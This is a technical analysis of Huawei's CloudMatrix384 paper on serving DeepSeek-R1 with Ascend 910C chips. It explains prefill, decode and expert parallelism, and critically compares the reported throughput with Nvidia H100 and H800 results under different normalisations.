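# DeepSeek-R1 Serving Throughput on Huawei CloudMatrix384 Compared with Nvidia H100 and H800

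## What did Huawei and SiliconFlow test, and how does the system work?

CloudMatrix384 is a data-centre computer that Huawei built to train and run large AI models. It connects 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips over one fast network. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, June 2025) describes the machine and reports measurements of how fast it runs DeepSeek-R1, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of the paper's 46 authors, 36 work at Huawei and ten at SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that sells access to AI models it hosts.

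Zuo and colleagues compared a Huawei system with Nvidia's when serving the same model. They took their Nvidia figures from results that others had published for the H100 and the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Each Huawei chip processes fewer tokens per second than the best of those Nvidia results, but more per unit of rated computing power. Neither Nvidia chip was the company's newest. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), published the same month, describes running DeepSeek's model on the newer GB200 NVL72 system.

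### Prefill and decode

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It serves a request in two phases. In *prefill*, it processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. In *decode*, it produces the remaining tokens one step at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. In both phases, every layer of the model computes intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, that the model needs when it processes later tokens. The server stores these in the *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them.

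A server rarely decodes one request alone. It runs many side by side, and their number is the *batch size*. The average wait between tokens that one user sees is the *time per output token*, or TPOT. The two together fix the throughput:

tokens per second = batch size ÷ TPOT

A chip that decodes 100 requests at once with a TPOT of 50 milliseconds produces 2,000 tokens a second. A bigger batch usually raises throughput, but each step takes longer, so every user waits longer for the next token. This makes a decode throughput figure hard to interpret without its TPOT.

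Prefill and decode strain different parts of the chip, as a rough calculation shows. The chip must load each model weight from memory before computing with it. In an 8-bit format, a weight takes one byte, and the chip does one multiplication and one addition with it for each token in the batch, so *b* tokens give 2*b* operations per byte loaded. An Ascend 910C reads 3.2 terabytes a second from memory, and the efficiency ratios that Zuo and colleagues report imply a rated peak of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The chip can therefore do about 470 operations in the time it takes to load one byte, which corresponds to 235 tokens per weight. Memory bandwidth limits speed when the batch has fewer tokens than that, and arithmetic limits it when the batch has more.

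Prefill lands far above the line, since a batch in the Huawei tests held about 16,000 prompt tokens per chip. Decode tends to land below it. A chip that decodes 96 requests processes 96 new tokens at each step, or somewhat more with techniques such as multi-token prediction, which guesses an extra token ahead. The chip must also read a separate KV cache for each request, so a bigger batch means more cache to read. The usual rule of thumb is therefore that arithmetic limits prefill and memory bandwidth largely limits decode. However, a serving system can move decode a good way towards the arithmetic limit, and most of the design below is meant to do that.

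### A model in many pieces

DeepSeek-R1 is a *mixture-of-experts* model with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are used to process each token. Most of its layers contain 256 sub-networks called routed experts, and a small routing network picks eight of them for each token. Every token also passes through one shared expert. The model's attention method, multi-head latent attention, compresses the KV cache by up to 93.3%, according to Zuo and colleagues.

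Activating few experts saves arithmetic but makes the memory problem worse. If a single chip processed those 96 tokens, each token would go to eight of 256 experts, so an average expert would receive three tokens, far fewer than 235. The chip would load an entire expert to do very little computation. The model also would not fit on one chip. At one byte per parameter, it needs about 671 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB in a server of eight H800s.

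*Expert parallelism* deals with both difficulties. The operator spreads the experts over many chips, and each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts. An expert then receives tokens from the entire group, so each load of its weights serves hundreds of tokens. Each chip also holds fewer weights, which leaves memory for more KV cache and so for a bigger batch. The effect is large on Nvidia hardware too. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, decoded DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1, on 72 H100s. They got 5.2 times the throughput of their older method, which splits individual layers across 16 GPUs, and credited much of the gain to batches four times as large. The developers of vLLM, another open-source serving program, add that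 splitting layers suits DeepSeek's attention badly because the chips duplicate part of the work.

The drawback is added communication, because tokens have to travel to their experts and back in every expert layer, at every step. DeepSeek spreads decode over 144 H800s in 18 servers, with two routed experts and a copy of the shared one on each GPU. At that scale, traffic has to leave the server, and on Nvidia's systems of this generation the links between servers are much slower than the links within them. The test figures that come with *DeepEP*, the communication library DeepSeek wrote for this job, put an H800's links within a server at about 160 GB/s and its network card at about 50 GB/s.

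### The hardware

Huawei designed a network without that step down. The Ascend 910C, which Huawei calls an NPU (neural-network processing unit), is a package of two identical processor dies that share 128 GB of memory. Each server has eight NPUs and four of Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs. The full machine has 48 servers in 12 racks, plus four racks of network switches. Its 384 NPUs have 49.2 TB of memory in total.

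All the NPUs and CPUs are connected by Huawei's Unified Bus network. Each server contains seven switch chips, and their links to the central switches can carry as much traffic as the links inside the server. Zuo and colleagues found that bandwidth between two servers is within 3% of bandwidth inside one, and that a message between servers takes less than a microsecond longer. The 48 servers therefore behave almost like one for software that spreads experts over hundreds of chips. Huawei began the design before mixture-of-experts models became common, so its good fit with DeepSeek-R1 is partly luck.

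A separate network carries KV caches from the chips that do prefill to the chips that do decode, so the transfers don't interfere with decode traffic. Each request needs only one transfer, so a slower link is enough.

Each die has 24 cores for matrix arithmetic, 48 vector cores for simpler operations on lists of numbers, and engines that only copy data. Much of the serving software assigns work to these different units.

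### The test layout

Zuo and colleagues used 256 of the 384 NPUs, which they accessed through Huawei's cloud service. They ran prefill and decode on separate chips, as DeepSeek and the SGLang team also do, because a long prompt arriving during decoding would otherwise delay everyone's next token.

| | Decode | Prefill |
|---|---|---|
| NPUs | 160, as one group | 96, as six groups of 16 |
| Dies per group | 320 | 32 |
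| Expert parallelism | EP320 | EP32 |
| Experts per die | 1 | 10 |

The 320 dies of the decode group hold one expert each: the 256 routed experts, 32 duplicates of routed experts, and 32 copies of the shared expert. This means experts don't have to take turns on the same processor. At 96 requests per NPU, with multi-token prediction adding a second token to each, the group processes 30,720 tokens per step. Perfectly even routing would send about 850 of them to each routed expert and 960 to each copy of the shared one. Both figures are well above the 235 estimated above, so memory reads should no longer limit the speed of the expert layers. Larger batches don't help attention in the same way, because it still has to read each request's own cache.

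Some experts receive far more tokens than others, and the whole group waits for the busiest die, so the system duplicates the busiest experts to split their load. In the SGLang team's tests, placing and duplicating experts according to demand made decode 2.54 times as fast and prefill 1.49 times as fast, although the team tuned the placement on the same kind of text that it used for the test.

Prefill uses small groups because each expert receives plenty of tokens anyway. Prompts vary in length, so if each die processed whole prompts, those with short ones would finish early and sit idle. For most of the attention layer's work, CloudMatrix-Infer, the serving software in the paper, instead joins the prompts end to end and divides the tokens equally among the dies. For the central attention computation, where a token's position in its prompt matters, each die handles a few of the model's 128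 attention heads for all the prompts. Switching between these arrangements requires two extra data exchanges per layer, which Zuo and colleagues describe as adding relatively little overhead on this network.

A third pool uses the CPU memory of the same 32 servers. It stores KV caches from earlier requests, so a prompt that begins with the same tokens as an earlier one can skip part of prefill. When the pool held the caches for 90% of the prompt tokens, prefill throughput was 2.28 times what it was without the pool.

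Zuo and colleagues measured prefill and decode separately, to match the method used for their Nvidia baselines. Their throughput figures are therefore for each phase alone, not for a complete service under live traffic.

### One token through a decode step

At the start of an expert layer, a token exists as a list of 7,168 numbers on its home die, the one that holds the KV cache of its request. The die has just finished the attention computation. What follows happens in every expert layer:

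1. The routing network scores the 256 routed experts and picks eight.
2. The home die compresses the token from 16-bit numbers to INT8, an 8-bit integer format. This shrinks it from 14 KB to 7 KB, plus half a kilobyte for the scaling factor that the receiver needs to interpret the integers.
3. For each chosen expert, a vector core on the home die works out an address in the memory of the die that holds it, and writes the token straight there. A label records where the token came from.
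4. Once all its tokens are out, each die sends the others a flag and a count of what it sent them. The receiving die waits for all the flags, then gathers the tokens into one block.
5. The expert processes the block.
6. Each result travels back to its home die in the same way, this time uncompressed at 14 KB. The home die waits for all eight, multiplies each by the weight that the router gave that expert, sums them, and adds the output of the shared expert.

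Sending the token (steps 2 to 4) is called *dispatch*, and step 6 is called *combine*. A more conventional design needs three rounds in which every chip exchanges data with every other chip: one to share where the tokens are going, one to send the tokens, and one to send the results. It also compresses the tokens only after they arrive, so dispatch sends nearly twice as much data over the network.

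The direct write in step 3 is probably the most distinctive part. Ascend chips normally hand transfers to a copying engine, whose startup delay hardly matters for a large block of data but does matter in decode, which sends many small messages. The vector cores avoid this delay by writing directly into remote memory, but every die must reserve space in advance for the most that any other die could send it. With 320 dies and 96 tokens each, Zuo and colleagues put this at about 645 MB per die, roughly 1% of its share of the memory.

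### How fast is the communication?

Zuo and colleagues timed dispatch and combine separately from the rest of the system and compared the results with those of DeepSeek's library on H800s. With 256 participants and 128 tokens each, dispatch took 152 microseconds on the Huawei system, compared with 194 on the H800s, and combine took 149 microseconds, compared with 360. Each participant was one Huawei die or one H800 GPU. A Huawei package contains two dies, so the test used 128 Huawei packages and 256 H800s.

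These times add up across the 58 of DeepSeek-R1's 61 layers that contain experts. If nothing else ran at the same time, communication would take about 17 milliseconds of each decode step on the Huawei system and 32 milliseconds on the H800s. The TPOT target in these tests was 50 milliseconds.

The advantage depends on scale, more so than the paper suggests. Zuo and colleagues report lower times than the H800 at every group size from 8 to 256, but the H800 times in their comparison are partly out of date. On 5 June 2025 DeepSeek announced an update that makes more use of the fast links inside a server. With its revised figures the comparison looks like this, in microseconds:

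| Participants | Dispatch, Huawei | Dispatch, H800 | Combine, Huawei | Combine, H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 116 | 77 | 118 | 114 |
| 16 | 131 | 118 | 132 | 195 |
| 32 | 133 | 155 | 146 | 273 |
| 64 | 141 | 173 | 150 | 314 |
| 128 | 152 | 192 | 150 | 369 |
| 256 | 152 | 194 | 149 | 360 |

Within a single server of eight processors, the H800 is faster at both operations. It falls behind as more of the traffic goes through the network cards, as expected from the two designs. The bottom rows of the table cover large-scale decode, so the correction does not affect the comparison that matters most here.

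The bottom row also suggests what limits each system. Combine moves almost twice as much data as dispatch. On the H800s, combine takes almost twice as long, and both operations run at about 40 GB/s. That is not far below the network card's 50 GB/s, so the card is very likely the limit. On the Huawei system, the two operations take the same time, with combine running at 103 GB/s per die and dispatch at only 54. Something other than raw bandwidth must be slowing dispatch, perhaps the compression or the waiting for flags. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that the dispatch rate, which is 71 GB/s with eight dies, drops as the group grows, and they leave the problem for later work.

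These results are from mid-2025. The current release of DeepSeek's *DeepEP* is a complete rewrite, which DeepSeek says has up to 1.3 times the peak performance of the old version. DeepSeek's published tests of the new version use batches of about 8,000 tokens, so their results can't be compared with the decode times above.

### Hiding the communication

A serving system can also overlap communication with computation. It splits a batch into two *microbatches* and computes attention for one while the other's data travels to and from the experts. DeepSeek designed this scheme for its H800s, and both SGLang and CloudMatrix-Infer adopted versions of it.

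During decode, CloudMatrix-Infer splits each die's cores into two groups. Attention uses 16 matrix cores and 32 vector cores, while routing, dispatch, expert computation and combine use the remaining 8 matrix cores and 16 vector cores. With 4,096 tokens of cache per request and a batch of 96 per NPU, each group takes about 600 microseconds per layer for one microbatch, so neither waits long for the other. During prefill, the system instead divides the work by type of unit, with matrix cores doing the heavy arithmetic, vector cores sorting the tokens and adding up the results, and copying engines moving the data. The copying engines are slow to start, but this does not matter in prefill because the transfers are large.

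Zuo and colleagues measured each phase with and without the overlap. The overlap raised prefill throughput by 23 to 31%, but decode throughput by only 5.8 to 9.4%.

The prefill gain is close to the 27 to 35% that LMSYS reported for SGLang on H100s. The decode gain is well below SGLang's 35%, which comes from a simulation of multi-token prediction. The SGLang team doubled the batch, halved the cache and inserted dummy operations to make attention realistically slow, and slower attention leaves more time to hide communication. In the team's tests without the simulation, the gain was 25.5% at 256 tokens per GPU. At 32 tokens, the overlap made decode 27% slower, because two small batches use a chip less efficiently than one larger batch. The overlap broke even somewhere between 64 and 128 tokens. A Huawei die handles about 96 per step, so a modest gain is not surprising.

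The main reason for the small gain is probably that Huawei's system has less communication time to hide. Dispatch and combine together take 301 microseconds at 256 participants, compared with 554 on the H800s, and overlap can only recover time that communication would otherwise waste. Splitting the die also reduces the gain, because it leaves attention with 16 matrix cores. Without overlap, attention could use all 24 and would, at best, finish in two thirds of the time. DeepSeek's library avoids this slowdown in decode because the H800's network card moves the data in the background and leaves the GPU's processors free.

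## How many tokens per second did each chip process?

With these techniques combined, each Ascend 910C processed 5,655 prompt tokens a second in prefill and produced 1,943 tokens a second in decode. Each of the SGLang team's H100s processed 6,288 and produced 2,172, or 11 to 12% more. The 910C leads only when Zuo and colleagues divide each chip's throughput by its rated computing power. These figures count each 910C, a package of two dies, as one chip.

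In the default result, each CloudMatrix384 chip processed 5,655 tokens per second during prefill. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 6,688, which is a projection that assumes every expert receives equal work.

### Where the Nvidia figures come from

All seven Nvidia figures in the comparison match tables that LMSYS published in May 2025. LMSYS gives throughput per server, and dividing by the eight GPUs in each server reproduces every figure to the nearest token. But the figures were measured in three quite different ways: in a live service, in a benchmark and from a performance trace.

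Atlas Cloud, which lent the SGLang team its H100s, reprints DeepSeek's statistics for its own live service in *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Chinese time, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens for users of the website, app and API. They ran on an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each. Each server averaged about 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill or 14,800 output tokens per second in decode.

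These averages seem to include the time servers sat idle while in service. At 73,700 tokens a second, processing 608 billion tokens would take about 95 servers a full day, and at 14,800 a second, 168 billion would take about 131. The total, just under 227, is almost exactly the number DeepSeek had in service. DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, when demand fell, but any remaining idle time lowers the averages. The production figures therefore show an H800's throughput on an ordinary day, which is below its maximum.

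The input figure also needs a correction. For 56.3% of the input tokens, DeepSeek reused a KV cache stored on disk. Removing those tokens gives the number in the comparison:

73,700 ÷ 8 ≈ 9,213 input tokens per second per GPU

9,213 × (1 − 0.563) ≈ 4,026 computed tokens per second per GPU

Without the correction, DeepSeek's live service would have the highest prefill throughput here because of its cache. The corrected figure slightly understates the H800's throughput, because each new token still has to attend to the cached tokens before it.

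SGLang's figures come from a benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 on 32 H100s for prefill and 72 for decode. The team tested each phase as if the other had unlimited resources, so neither waited for the other. It ran prefill once with the model's own routing and once with experts chosen at random within the model's routing rules. The second run approximates perfect load balance because random choice spreads tokens almost evenly across experts.

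The traces come from DeepSeek's *profile data*, which are timed records of the operations its GPUs run. DeepSeek published them so that other developers could study how it overlaps communication with computation, and LMSYS used them to estimate throughput. The prefill trace covers 32 GPUs with 16,000 prompt tokens per GPU, and the decode trace covers 128 GPUs with 128 requests per GPU. Zuo and colleagues write that the high prefill throughput "may reflect" nearly ideal load balance. DeepSeek states that it simulated perfectly balanced routing for these traces, so the estimates belong with the other perfect-balance results.

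### Prefill

Prompts were 4,096 tokens long in every row except DeepSeek's live service, where users sent prompts of all lengths. The last column shows what Zuo and colleagues call compute efficiency.

| System | Expert load | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens/s per TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix-Infer, Ascend 910C | Default | 5,655 | 3.76 |
| SGLang, H100 | Default | 6,288 | 3.18 |
| DeepSeek production, H800 | Live traffic | 4,026 | 2.03 |
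| CloudMatrix-Infer, Ascend 910C | Perfect balance | 6,688 | 4.45 |
| SGLang, H100 | Perfect balance | 7,417 | 3.75 |
| DeepSeek profile, H800 | Perfect balance | 7,839 | 3.96 |

Perfect balance adds 18% to both the Huawei and the SGLang result, so the Huawei chip reaches 90% of the H100's throughput whether both figures assume it or neither does. Huawei appears faster only if its projected 6,688 tokens per second with perfect balance is compared with SGLang's default 6,288.

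It isn't entirely clear whether the 6,688 figure was projected or measured. Zuo and colleagues call the perfect-balance results "projected performance", but a paragraph later they describe the system as "tested" under that condition. Either way, the figure is an upper limit for this software, and they treat the gap between 5,655 and 6,688 as room to improve their load balancing.

Throughput also fell as prompts grew, on both SGLang's H100s and the Huawei system, because attention takes longer per token when there are more earlier tokens to attend to. On the H100s, default throughput was about 7,210 tokens a second with prompts of roughly 1,000 tokens, 6,820 with 2,000 and 6,288 with 4,000.

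### Decode

The KV cache held about 4,000 tokens per request in the first three rows below. In DeepSeek's live service, the average was 4,989.

| System | Requests per chip | TPOT | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens/s per TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix-Infer, Ascend 910C | 96 | 49.4 ms | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| SGLang, H100 (simulated multi-token prediction) | 128 | about 55.6 ms | 2,172 | 1.10 |
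| DeepSeek profile, H800 | 128 | about 50.2 ms | 2,325 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek production, H800 | n/a | about 50 ms | 1,850 | 0.93 |

Per chip, Huawei's system processed 5% more tokens per second than DeepSeek's live service, 11% fewer than SGLang and 16% fewer than the DeepSeek profile. Zuo and colleagues fairly point out that SGLang and the profile used larger batches, 128 requests compared with 96, but they chose 96 to keep the time per output token (TPOT) under 50 milliseconds.

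The two Nvidia systems with 128 requests probably missed the 50-millisecond target by more than the table shows. TPOT should equal batch size divided by throughput. For the Huawei chip, 96 ÷ 1,943 gives the reported 49.4 milliseconds. For SGLang, 128 ÷ 2,172 gives 59 milliseconds instead of the reported 55.6, and for the DeepSeek profile, 128 ÷ 2,325 gives 55 instead of 50.2. If the batch sizes and throughputs are right, both systems would need smaller batches to get under 50 milliseconds, which would reduce their lead over Huawei by an amount the published figures don't show.

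DeepSeek's live service was closer to Huawei's operating point. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, a TPOT of 45 to 50 milliseconds. At 1,850 tokens a second per GPU, that means each GPU served 84 to 93 requests at once. But the service processed longer contexts and handled real traffic, so Huawei's 5% lead does not show that its chip is faster.

For the Huawei decode figure, Zuo and colleagues also assume that the token guessed by multi-token prediction is right 70% of the time, so a step yields 1.7 tokens on average. SGLang's figure uses the same 70%, so the assumption does not favour either system. At 1.7 tokens per step, a TPOT of 49.4 milliseconds means that a step takes about 84 milliseconds. If fewer than 68% of the guesses were right, the TPOT would rise above Huawei's 50-millisecond target.

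With 96 requests, the extra token also raised the time per layer by 44%, from 874 to 1,260 microseconds. Each step therefore took 1.44 times as long but produced 1.7 times as many tokens, a net gain of about 18% in throughput. Across the batch sizes that Zuo and colleagues tested, the gain ranged from 6 to 49% and was largest for small batches.

### Dividing by rated compute

The efficiency column comes from a simple formula:

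compute efficiency = tokens per second per chip ÷ rated peak TFLOPS

Dividing each chip's throughput by its efficiency recovers the divisor, which is the chip's peak TFLOPS. For the Huawei chip, 6,688 ÷ 4.45 is about 1,503. Zuo and colleagues give its 16-bit peak as 752 TFLOPS, and twice that is 1,504, so they evidently counted 8-bit operations at double the 16-bit rate. (Their introduction gives the 8-bit peak as 1,054 TFLOPS, which must be a slip for 1,504, because 6,688 ÷ 1,054 would give an efficiency of 6.35.) For the H100, 7,417 ÷ 3.75 is about 1,978. The H800 rows give the same divisor, and LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) lists the H800's 8-bit peak as 1,979 TFLOPS.

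The Huawei chip has 76% of the rated compute of either Nvidia chip. It delivers about 90% of SGLang's throughput in both prefill and decode, so its efficiency, or throughput per unit of rated compute, is about 18% higher (0.90 ÷ 0.76 = 1.18). Compared with the DeepSeek profile, it delivers 85% of the throughput in prefill and 84% in decode, which makes its efficiency 12% and 10% higher. The compute ratio is also 76% for 16-bit peaks (752 TFLOPS versus the H800's 989), so using them would not change these results.

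One TFLOPS is a trillion operations per second, so an efficiency of 3.76 means the system processed 3.76 tokens for every trillion operations the chip could have done. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, which require about 74 billion operations, so a chip that spent every operation on that work would process 13.5 tokens per trillion. In default prefill, the Huawei chip reaches 28% of this maximum and SGLang's H100 reaches 24%. In decode, they reach about 10% and 8%. Actual use of the arithmetic units is somewhat higher, because the estimate leaves out the attention computation over earlier tokens and, in decode, the work on rejected guesses. Both systems still leave most of their rated compute unused, though Huawei's leaves slightly less.

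Raw throughput matters more directly to someone who has to serve a given number of users. At 90% of the H100's speed, about 11 Huawei chips do the work of 10 H100s. Huawei's lead in throughput per unit of rated compute doesn't account for price or electricity, and it matters only if rated compute is the right basis for comparison.

The raw figures do not support the research company Forrester's claim that 6,688 tokens per second in prefill and 1,943 in decode were "better than NVIDIA H100 on similar loads". The prefill figure is Huawei's projection assuming perfect balance. It exceeds SGLang's default H100 result, but SGLang reached 7,417 under the same assumption. In decode, Huawei's 1,943 is lower than SGLang's 2,172. The only Nvidia decode result it exceeds is from DeepSeek's live service, which ran on H800s. By September 2025, LMSYS was reporting 3.8 times the H100's prefill throughput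 and 4.8 times its decode throughput on Nvidia's newer GB200.

### Throughput against waiting time

The figure of 1,943 tokens a second per chip applies only if users accept about 20 tokens a second each. When Zuo and colleagues limited the time per output token (TPOT) to 30 milliseconds, they cut the batch from 96 requests per chip to 24, and decode throughput fell to 974 tokens a second. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, they cut the batch to eight, and throughput fell to 538. Each user then received about 67 tokens a second, but the operator would need 3.6 times as many chips as at 20 tokens a second for the same total output.

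Spreading the experts so widely helps much less when batches are small. With eight requests per chip and perfectly even routing, each routed expert receives only about 71 tokens per step, compared with about 850 at 96 requests per chip, so memory bandwidth limits the expert layers again.

The throughput reported for the 30-millisecond limit is probably a little low. Dividing 24 requests by 974 tokens a second gives a TPOT of 24.6 milliseconds, so there seems to have been room for a few more requests. None of the Nvidia baselines has a result near 30 or 15 milliseconds, so the comparison doesn't show which system would have higher throughput at those speeds.

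Shorter texts raise throughput because each request needs less KV cache, which allows larger batches. With latency still under 50 milliseconds, the Huawei chip produced 2,360 tokens a second with 2,048-token prompts and 256-token outputs, and 2,733 with prompts and outputs of 1,024 tokens each.

In a comparable SGLang test with short, 2,000-token prompts and no multi-token prediction, each H100 produced about 2,785 tokens a second, 18% more than the Huawei chip's 2,360. But each H100 was decoding 256 requests at once, which works out to a TPOT of 92 milliseconds, nearly twice the Huawei chip's. LMSYS puts the H100 figure at around 100 milliseconds.

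## Is the comparison with Nvidia like for like?

The comparison is only partly like for like. All the systems ran models with the same architecture on texts of similar length, but the tests differed in latency, number format, scale and working conditions. Some of these differences favor Huawei and others favor Nvidia. The choice of what to divide throughput by matters most, because Huawei's decode lead over the two best Nvidia results depends on it.

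### Rated compute or memory bandwidth?

Dividing throughput by peak TFLOPS is a reasonable way to measure how well a system uses its chips when arithmetic limits the speed, as it does in prefill. Zuo and colleagues timed large INT8 matrix multiplications on a single Huawei die. The multiplications ran at 77 to 83% of the die's peak arithmetic rate but used at most 327 GB/s of memory bandwidth, about a fifth of what the die has. A chip with more TFLOPS should therefore process more prompt tokens.

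Decode depends much more on memory. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's account of its hardware choices, explains that attention in decode mostly multiplies a matrix by a vector, so the chip does little arithmetic with each number it loads. The experts add to the memory traffic. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), a report by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, points out that a large batch can force the chips to load nearly all 671 billion parameters.

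If memory bandwidth limits throughput, it is better to compare the chips by throughput per unit of bandwidth. The Ascend 910C has a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second, and the H100 and H800 each have 3.35.

| System | Decode tokens/s per TFLOPS | Decode tokens/s per TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix-Infer, Ascend 910C | 1.29 | 607 |
| SGLang, H100 | 1.10 | 648 |
| DeepSeek profile, H800 | 1.17 | 694 |
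| DeepSeek production, H800 | 0.93 | 552 |

If throughput is divided by memory bandwidth instead of rated compute, Huawei's 18% lead over SGLang becomes a 6% deficit, and its 10% lead over the DeepSeek profile becomes a 13% deficit. Huawei keeps its lead only over DeepSeek's live service. The Huawei chip has 76% of the Nvidia chips' rated compute but 96% of their bandwidth, so dividing by bandwidth gives almost the same comparison as the raw figures.

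Dividing throughput by memory bandwidth doesn't give a clean comparison either. DeepSeek's compressed KV cache takes about 70 KB per token, according to Zhao and colleagues, so 96 requests with 4,096 tokens each need roughly 28 GB. The Huawei chip can read that in 9 milliseconds, and could read its entire 128 GB of memory in 40 milliseconds. A decode step lasts about 84 milliseconds, so memory reads probably don't fill the whole step, even if the chip loads its weights twice, once for each microbatch. Multi-token prediction also shifts the balance towards arithmetic, because the chip can compute attention for two tokens each time it reads a cache. Decode on this system seems to fall between the compute and bandwidth limits, which would put its efficiency between 6% below and 18% above SGLang's.

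Huawei's advantage per TFLOPS does not seem to come from better attention code. In a compute-heavy test, Huawei's attention software used 65.4% of the die's peak compute, and DeepSeek's used 66.7% of an H800's. In a memory-heavy test, Huawei's used 84.1% of memory bandwidth and DeepSeek's used 89.6%. Faster communication between chips is a likelier explanation.

The measure is also flawed because it favors chips with low rated compute. Nvidia's H20 has a peak of 296 TFLOPS, 15% of the H800's. LMSYS reports that an eight-GPU H20 server processed 16,500 input tokens a second in prefill and generated 5,700 output tokens a second in decode, with 4,096-token inputs. That is about 7.0 and 2.4 tokens a second per TFLOPS, nearly twice Huawei's efficiency in both phases. The measure would therefore rank the H20 first of the four chips, even though each H20 processed only a third as many prompt tokens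 as an H100.

### Guessing the second token

Multi-token prediction relies on a small extra module, a single layer deep, that DeepSeek trained along with the model. The main model checks each of the module's guesses in its next step and discards the wrong ones. With an acceptance rate *p*, a step yields 1 + *p* tokens on average, so:

time per output token = step time ÷ (1 + *p*)

Since the extra token makes each layer take 44% longer on the Huawei system, the technique pays only if the model accepts more than about 44% of the guesses. Neither Zuo and colleagues nor the SGLang team measured the 70% rate behind their results. Holding the Huawei step at 84 milliseconds shows how much depends on that number:

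| Guesses accepted | TPOT | Tokens/s per Huawei chip |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.0 ms | 1,715 |
| 60% | 52.5 ms | 1,830 |
| 70% (assumed) | 49.4 ms | 1,943 |
| 85% | 45.4 ms | 2,115 |
| 90% | 44.2 ms | 2,170 |

The assumed 70% acceptance rate is probably too low for DeepSeek's models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 85 to 90% across a range of topics, and Zhao and colleagues report 80 to 90% in real use. A higher rate would raise both Huawei's and SGLang's results. DeepSeek's production figure would stay the same because it doesn't use an assumed rate, so at 85% acceptance Huawei's lead over it would grow from 5% to 14%.

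SGLang's figure of 2,172 tokens a second has a separate weakness, which is that it relies on simulated multi-token prediction. The team simulated the technique because SGLang did not yet fully support it alongside its method of distributing attention. LMSYS does not mention including the time taken by the module that predicts the extra tokens. If the simulation left out that time, the figure is slightly too high. The error would be small, because on the Huawei system the 61 main layers take about 77 of the step's 84 milliseconds, leaving about 7 for the prediction module and everything else.

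A later Huawei result shows how much the acceptance rate can affect reported throughput. In *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*, Huawei's xDeepServe team (2025) reported 2,400 tokens a second per 910C at a TPOT of about 50 milliseconds. Each chip decoded 120 requests with a step of 93 milliseconds, and the model accepted about 90% of the guesses. The team had the model always pick its most probable next token (greedy sampling), which tends to make guessing easier. At 70% acceptance, the same step would give about 2,190 tokens a second and a TPOT of nearly 55 milliseconds. A little under half of the improvement over 1,943 tokens a second therefore comes from the higher acceptance rate.

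### Batch size, latency and scale

Differences in latency favor Nvidia in this comparison, because SGLang and the DeepSeek profile used larger batches and probably missed the 50-millisecond target. Huawei's measurements for batches of 24 and 96 requests allow a rough correction. They fit a fixed time of about 16 milliseconds per token plus a third of a millisecond for each request in the batch. If the Nvidia systems had the same fixed time, a 50-millisecond limit would reduce SGLang to about 2,020 tokens a second with a batch of 101 requests, and the DeepSeek profile to about 2,230 tokens a second with a batch of 111. Huawei's deficit in raw throughput would shrink from 11% to 4% against SGLang and from 16% to 13% against the profile. These estimates are sensitive to the assumed fixed time, and at 22 milliseconds SGLang's lead would disappear.

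Fifty milliseconds per token may also be slower than a commercial provider wants. The xDeepServe team aims for 35 milliseconds in most cases on Huawei's own cloud, and none of the Nvidia baselines includes a result at that speed.

In prefill, the wait for the first token looks similar on both systems. Zuo and colleagues found that reusing half of a prompt's cache cut the wait by 861 milliseconds, or 34%, which implies a wait of about 2.5 seconds without reuse. LMSYS reports 2 to 5 seconds for SGLang.

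Huawei's larger deployment gives it an advantage in the comparison with SGLang. Huawei spread decode over 160 chips, while the SGLang team used 72. Expert computation in SGLang was 25% slower than in DeepSeek's profile, and LMSYS suggests that using fewer servers may be the reason, since each GPU has to load more experts. More H100s might therefore have raised SGLang's throughput per chip. However, SGLang's expert placement was tuned to the test text, which raises its result.

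### A live service against a controlled test

Huawei tested its system with uniform requests on fully loaded chips, which gives it an advantage over DeepSeek's live service. In that service, the H800 reached only 51% of its profile throughput in prefill and 80% in decode, which suggests how large the advantage is. If Huawei's throughput fell by the same proportions in live use, its perfect-balance prefill figure would drop from 6,688 to about 3,430 and its decode figure from 1,943 to about 1,550. Both are below what DeepSeek's H800s achieved with real traffic.

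The discount is crude because the profile assumed perfect load balance and a slower TPOT, and Huawei's system may handle uneven demand better or worse. But the loss is large enough that Huawei's lead over the live service (40% in default prefill and 5% in decode) could easily come from the test conditions alone.

### INT8 against FP8

DeepSeek's models use FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that the 910C does not support, so SiliconFlow converted DeepSeek-R1 to INT8. Both formats can represent at most 256 distinct values. INT8 spaces them evenly, while FP8 places them closer together near zero and farther apart for larger numbers. A single very large number in a list therefore makes INT8 less precise for the small numbers, because its evenly spaced values must cover a wider range.

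SiliconFlow's conversion limits this damage without retraining the model. It uses a separate scale for each token and for each output channel of the weights. It also applies transformations that even out extreme values before rounding, and keeps sensitive parts of the model, such as some normalisation layers, in 16- or 32-bit formats.

The two formats use the same amount of memory, and the H100's rated peak speed is the same in both, so the choice of format alone gives neither side much of a speed advantage. It would make the comparison unfair only if Huawei had gained speed by accepting worse answers.

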